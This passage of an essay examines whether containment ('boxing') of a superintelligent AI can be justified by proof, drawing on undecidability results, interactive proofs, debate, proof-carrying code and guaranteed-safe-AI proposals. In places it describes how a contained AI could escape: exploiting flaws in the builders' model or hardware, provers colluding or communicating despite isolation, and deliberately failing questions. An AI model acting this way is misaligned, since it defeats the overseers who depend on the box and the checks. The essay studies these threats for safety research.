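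This answer works only if the doubt has limits. If the mere possibility of an undetectable ability is enough for doubt, then we can't be confident about a pocket calculator either, and the argument gives us no reason to worry more about a superintelligence. It also couldn't help anyone choose between two boxes. The pessimist therefore needs a reason to doubt some judgements more than others.

The record of chess endings is a reason to doubt some claims that a box will hold an AI, even if the AI has no unknowable powers. In 1972 there was good reason to doubt that two knights could hold out against a rook and bishop. The pieces could move freely, nobody could search all the possibilities, and an analyst who had studied the ending closely disagreed with the textbooks. There was no comparable reason to doubt that a bishop can attack only squares of its own colour. Someone who wants to answer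 the pessimist about a particular box has to show that their confidence in it is like confidence in the rule about bishops. They need a reason why no action available to the AI would let it escape, and evidence that the AI really has no other actions.

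## Whether proof can replace human judgement

A proof that none of an AI's available actions leads to escape would be a better reason to trust a box than any expert's opinion, because it would cover actions that nobody had thought of. A tablebase amounts to such a proof for a chess ending, but it has to list every position. A useful AI could bring about far too many situations to list, so its builders would need a much shorter proof. Computer scientists have shown that for some games no general method can determine who wins, but also that a weak checker can sometimes verify claims made by a prover of unlimited ability.

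### Games too hard for anyone

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time it takes to decide which chess player can force checkmate from any given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. Ordinary chess has only one size of board, so they considered n × n boards of any size. Each side still has one king, but the numbers of queens, rooks, bishops and pawns increase with the board, according to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*.

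If a method took 2^n steps, where n is the board's width in squares, a board 20 squares wide would take about a million steps and one 100 squares wide about 10^30. At a billion steps a second, the larger board would take 40 trillion years. The real growth rate may differ, but for any method that works for all positions, the number of steps grows exponentially in the worst case. This has been proved, unlike the security of AES-256, so a superintelligence couldn't find a shortcut that people have missed.

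However, the theorem doesn't establish how hard any particular board is. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) notes that J. M. Robson proved the same result for Go and checkers, yet Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers on its ordinary board. A game with many possible moves isn't necessarily hard either. Fraenkel later pointed out that a moderately large game of Nim has more possible moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. Bouton's rule works because Nim's structure is so simple, and builders could try to give a box a similarly simple structure.

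For some games, no method works, however long it runs. Magic: The Gathering is a card game in which players build decks from more than 20,000 different cards. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) constructed a position in which the cards carry out a computer program. Creatures on the table serve as the computer's memory, and each of 18 creature types represents a different symbol. Each turn, one player has to play the only card in her hand. At one point in each cycle, this kills the creature representing the symbol the program is reading, and other cards automatically create a replacement representing the new symbol.

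Neither player has any real choice for the rest of the game, and Alice wins if and only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will stop, so none can tell whether Alice wins. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) extends this kind of construction to another commercial card game.

This doesn't contradict Zermelo's theorem, which covers games with a finite number of positions. In Magic, the number of creatures on the table has no upper limit. Alice still either wins or doesn't, but not even a superintelligence could have a procedure that gives the right answer every time.

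### Whether containment is uncomputable

Turing's theorem is also the basis of a well-known argument against boxing. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that the limits of computing itself make containment impossible in principle.

Suppose a test, Harm, could always determine correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so we could use Harm to find out whether T stops. Turing proved that no test can do this for every program, so Harm cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it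 act.

The proof rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program. But a keeper can use a more cautious test, which approves only programs it can prove harmless and so rejects many harmless ones too. A test for whether programs stop could work the same way, by approving only those in which every loop has a fixed limit. It would reject some programs that do stop, but would never approve one that runs for ever. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they call a machine containable only if the control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. A keeper needs the strategy to block every harmful machine, but doesn't need it to allow every harmless one.

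Their own example shows that people can solve particular cases of a problem that no general method can solve. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, and no method can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the best program known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state programs remained unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

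Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. They reply that a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and information about the whole state of the world to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. That may be true, but it is an argument about usefulness. It amounts to the objection that nobody wants an AI confined tightly enough to be safe, and computability theory adds little to it.

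Their proof also assumes that running T does no harm by itself, so that the new program does harm only when T stops. They justify this by saying that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. Harm then comes only from an explicit instruction that acts on the world. If builders could remove every such instruction from the machine's options, the answer to "will this program harm anyone?" would always be no. The theorem therefore counts much more against predicting what an AI will do with its freedom than against a hard constraint.

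### Questioning a prover that nobody trusts

The best case for the weaker party comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a far more powerful prover. In the lecture notes *Arthur-Merlin Proofs*, Bun (2023) quotes the analogy that gave one version its name. King Arthur recognises Merlin's supernatural intellect but doesn't trust him, and wants to know whether one of Merlin's claims is true.

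In an interactive proof, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover can convince it of a false claim with probability above 1/3, whatever strategy the prover uses. Repeating the protocol enough times and taking the majority result brings both error rates as close to zero as needed.

One of the simplest examples concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by relabelling its points. A graph with 100 points can be relabelled in about 10^158 ways. If two graphs are isomorphic, Merlin can prove it by giving the right relabelling. If they aren't, nobody knows how to write a short proof in every case, but Merlin can still convince Arthur by answering questions.

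1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. He relabels its points at random and shows Merlin the result.
3. Merlin has to say which graph Arthur started with.

Suppose one graph is a ring of six points and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, but no relabelling can break the ring in two, so Merlin can always tell which graph was relabelled. If the graphs are isomorphic, each is equally likely to have produced the relabelled graph, so Merlin has exactly a 50% chance of being right, the same as if he hadn't looked. Intelligence doesn't help him here, just as it didn't help the eavesdropper who intercepted a message encrypted with a one-time pad.

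If Merlin's claim is false, he passes all 20 rounds with probability (1/2)^20, or one in 1,048,576, so Arthur can trust a success. Arthur only has to toss coins, shuffle labels and compare answers, and doesn't need to understand how Merlin tells the graphs apart. But Merlin can always fail on purpose, just as the genies could withhold a proof, so Arthur learns nothing from a failure.

### Proving who wins a game

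Computer scientists have extended this method from graphs to games. Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved around 1990 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It includes the problem of deciding who wins in many games where the number of moves is limited in the same way.

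The claim that White can force a win means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on until White wins. Following every line of play would take far too long. Shamir's method turns the claim into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It replaces "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas also work for numbers other than 0 and 1, so Arthur can ask about moves that don't exist in the game.

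Suppose every move is a choice between 0 and 1. Merlin sends a polynomial g(x), which he says gives the value of the game after White's first move x. White needs only one winning move, so Arthur checks that 1 − (1 − g(0))(1 − g(1)) = 1. He then picks a random number r and asks Merlin to prove that the value after the imaginary move r really is g(r). They repeat this for each later move, except that on Black's turns Arthur multiplies g(0) by g(1), since White has to win after both replies. Once Arthur has picked a number for every move, he calculates the last value himself.

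If White can't force a win, Merlin has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the opening check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If Arthur picks r from p possible numbers, the wrong polynomial therefore gives the right value with probability at most d/p. With d = 3 and p a trillion, that is three in a trillion. Merlin is almost certainly left defending another false claim, then another, until Arthur's final calculation exposes him. Over a thousand rounds, his chance of getting away with it is at most three in a billion. (The full method uses remainders after division by a large prime, and adds rounds that keep the polynomials' degree low.)

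Generalised chess without a limit on moves is probably too hard for a single prover. But Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that MIP = NEXP, so a verifier who questions two provers separately can check a much larger class of claims. The verifier compares their answers for inconsistencies, like a detective with two suspects in different rooms. NEXP contains every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, including who wins at generalised chess.

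The theorem holds even if the two provers agree on any strategy they like beforehand. At least for protocols of this kind, this answers Yudkowsky's worry that genies might coordinate by predicting one another, because provers who have agreed on everything in advance don't need to predict anything. But the provers must not communicate during the questioning, and the July 2026 incident shows that supposedly isolated agents may find a way to do so.

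Arthur also assumes that he has a complete and exact statement of the rules, so these results apply only to closed games. He assumes that Merlin can't foresee his random numbers or corrupt his computer through messages. These last two assumptions, like the separation of the provers, depend on physical equipment. An interactive proof can therefore reduce how much equipment a keeper has to trust, but the keeper must still trust some.

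### Claims that depend on people's opinions

Most questions people would like to ask a superintelligence have no exact rules for answering them. Whether a contract is fair or a research plan is wise depends partly on human judgement, which theorists represent as an "oracle", a black box that anyone can consult but nobody can see inside. Shamir's method fails here because Arthur needs answers about imaginary moves, and a person who can judge either of two plans can't judge one whose first step is the number 7,316.

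In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can work for every computation that consults an oracle. For example, if the answer depends on every one of a million opinions, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues show that proofs are possible when the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the opinions change.

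Their example is a long legal contract written by an AI, in which people would have to judge every passage. Suppose the overall verdict would stay the same unless more than 1% of the judgements changed. To get a bad contract approved, the AI would have to misreport more than 1% of those judgements. If people then judge 460 passages chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false report is at least 1 − 0.99^460, or about 99%. The same sample size works whether the contract has ten thousand passages or ten million. The actual protocols are more complicated, partly because later questions may depend on earlier answers.

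Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and an important result shouldn't depend on a few of them. That is reasonable for a contract that is good or bad on the whole, but less so for a plan that one sentence could make catastrophic, because 460 random checks would almost certainly miss that sentence. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps if people make different mistakes, but not if everyone makes the same one, such as failing to see what an unfamiliar machine does.

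A more established approach is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judges between them. In theory, this lets a weak judge settle any problem in PSPACE, even when it involves an oracle. Chen and colleagues object that the two systems need equal abilities and that one must be truthful. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) criticises the original proposal for assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A later version of debate drops that assumption but covers fewer problems. A dishonest debater may also produce an argument whose flaw is too hard for the honest one to find.

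The case for debate is that people may be unable to judge a superhuman system without help. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) acknowledges that this could apply both to the system's behaviour and to the justifications it gives. Debate and spot checks could greatly reduce the number of judgements people have to make, but they still rely on the remaining judgements being good.

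### Software that carries its own proof

A more ambitious proposal would have a machine check everything against a written specification. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI run only as "proof-carrying code". People, with help from AI, specify what the software must and must not do. An AI writes the code along with a proof that it meets the specification, and secure hardware runs the code only if the proof passes a check. The AI never writes the program that checks the proof. One existing checker has only 300 lines of Python, so people can read all of it, however long and strange the proofs are.

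The specification can be simple, for example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But people would also need to specify requirements such as not driving humanity extinct, which nobody knows how to do. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the software could be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They hope that other AI tools will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes doing this for a network that had learned to add. An automated tool turned the network's method into Python, and a verification system then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it is far simpler than a system that can design medicines.

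Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only guaranteed way to control AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may find it. But builders can know only that they haven't found a proof, and one may exist that is far too long to write down. The ending between Karpov and Kasparov, for example, was a draw long before Stiller proved it. The argument does support refusing to rely on an unproved safety property if the harm from being wrong would be great enough.

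*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of such proposals, all with the same three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification under the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

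For a self-driving car, the specification would be a set of ranked rules, and the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. Monitors would check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still held, and if they didn't, the car would switch to a simpler backup with a smaller set of rules. The model can allow each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them, so Dalrymple and colleagues don't think engineers must predict exactly what people will do.

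"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. The lowest levels have no explicit model, or a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. At the highest level, builders need no model because the guarantee holds in every possible world. A four-bit channel partly meets this standard. Its limit on messages holds in any world where the AI has no other output, but whether the plans are safe still depends on the world.

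### A proof about a model

A proof of this kind holds in the real world only if the model is right. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that verification works by deduction from fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. Even with complete rules, engineers would need accurate data about the starting conditions. A proof that a drug is harmless, for example, would need a description of the patient's body.

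The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that one proposed specification would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example that is easier to specify, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of known sequences, engineers could specify this precisely. But a superintelligence might design a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. To exclude that, the specification would have to define danger by a sequence's effects on the human body.

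Dalrymple and colleagues make several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would need accurate models of its own, so such models must be possible. But they don't help much if only the AI has them, and the AI might not need them, since the pinball player succeeds without accurate predictions. A more persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and in a formal model they are at least written down where people can criticise them.

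They also say that a guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification according to the model, then over n steps it will meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε, the maximum chance of failure at each step, is one in a million, a system that takes a thousand steps is safe with probability of at least 99.9%, but after a million steps the guarantee falls to about 37%. Justifying a value for ε is hard. Engineers can estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, but a hostile AI would look for the situations where the model fails. ε has to hold for whatever the AI chooses to do, and experience with less capable systems can't establish that.

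Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade, even though no model of a bridge is perfect. But computers, unlike bridges, face opponents who search for weaknesses the engineers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro list detecting every physically possible attack among the unsolved problems.

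One reader of Dickson's post described a compromise from chip design, where engineers often prove that small components are correct and rely on randomised tests for the complete chip. Builders of a box could likewise prove correct only the part that enforces the limit, such as a filter that passes on only four bits. That would be much easier than proving that an AI's advice is good for the world. People have already verified seL4, the core of an operating system, though it took enormous effort, and AI tools should make such work easier.

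Recent research programmes also tend to treat proof as one source of evidence among several. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that high-assurance alignment will need both formal guarantees and empirical observations, and it includes a call for impossibility results. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, has since co-founded Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence. Tom Reed, who interviewed him in 2026, reports that Resolution isn't necessarily trying to produce a complete proof of safety. It might instead show that one family of algorithms works where another fails, which would help companies decide what to build.

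### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a proof with a good model might contain a mistake, and this can matter more than the risk it calculates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability given that the argument is sound. The argument may fail because of a flaw in the underlying theory, in the model of the problem, or in the calculation. If A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

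P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose builders calculate that a box has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing disastrously. Their argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 10%. Then

P(disaster) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The real risk is 100,000 times the calculated one, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the builders improved their design until the calculated risk was one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

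Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case, because some people feared that it would produce a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The collider was almost certainly safe, but nobody can be sure enough of a physical theory to put the chance of an error in it anywhere near 10^−40.

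The assumed 10% may be too low for a box. A flaw in the argument about the collider would have led to disaster only if nature happened to work in a dangerous way, whereas a hostile superintelligence would try to find the flaw and use it. If it were certain to succeed, the risk in the example would be one in 1,000.

Builders can reduce this risk by adding a second barrier with its own argument. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both arguments assume that the AI can affect the world only through its output channel, a single mistake about the hardware could cause both barriers to fail.

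A reliable proof checker can remove nearly all mistakes in the calculation, but it can't measure the chance that the builders described the hardware wrongly or left out something the AI could do. The one-in-1,000 figure has to come from people's judgement of how often careful descriptions of this kind turn out to be wrong, and nobody has a record of a superintelligence testing one.
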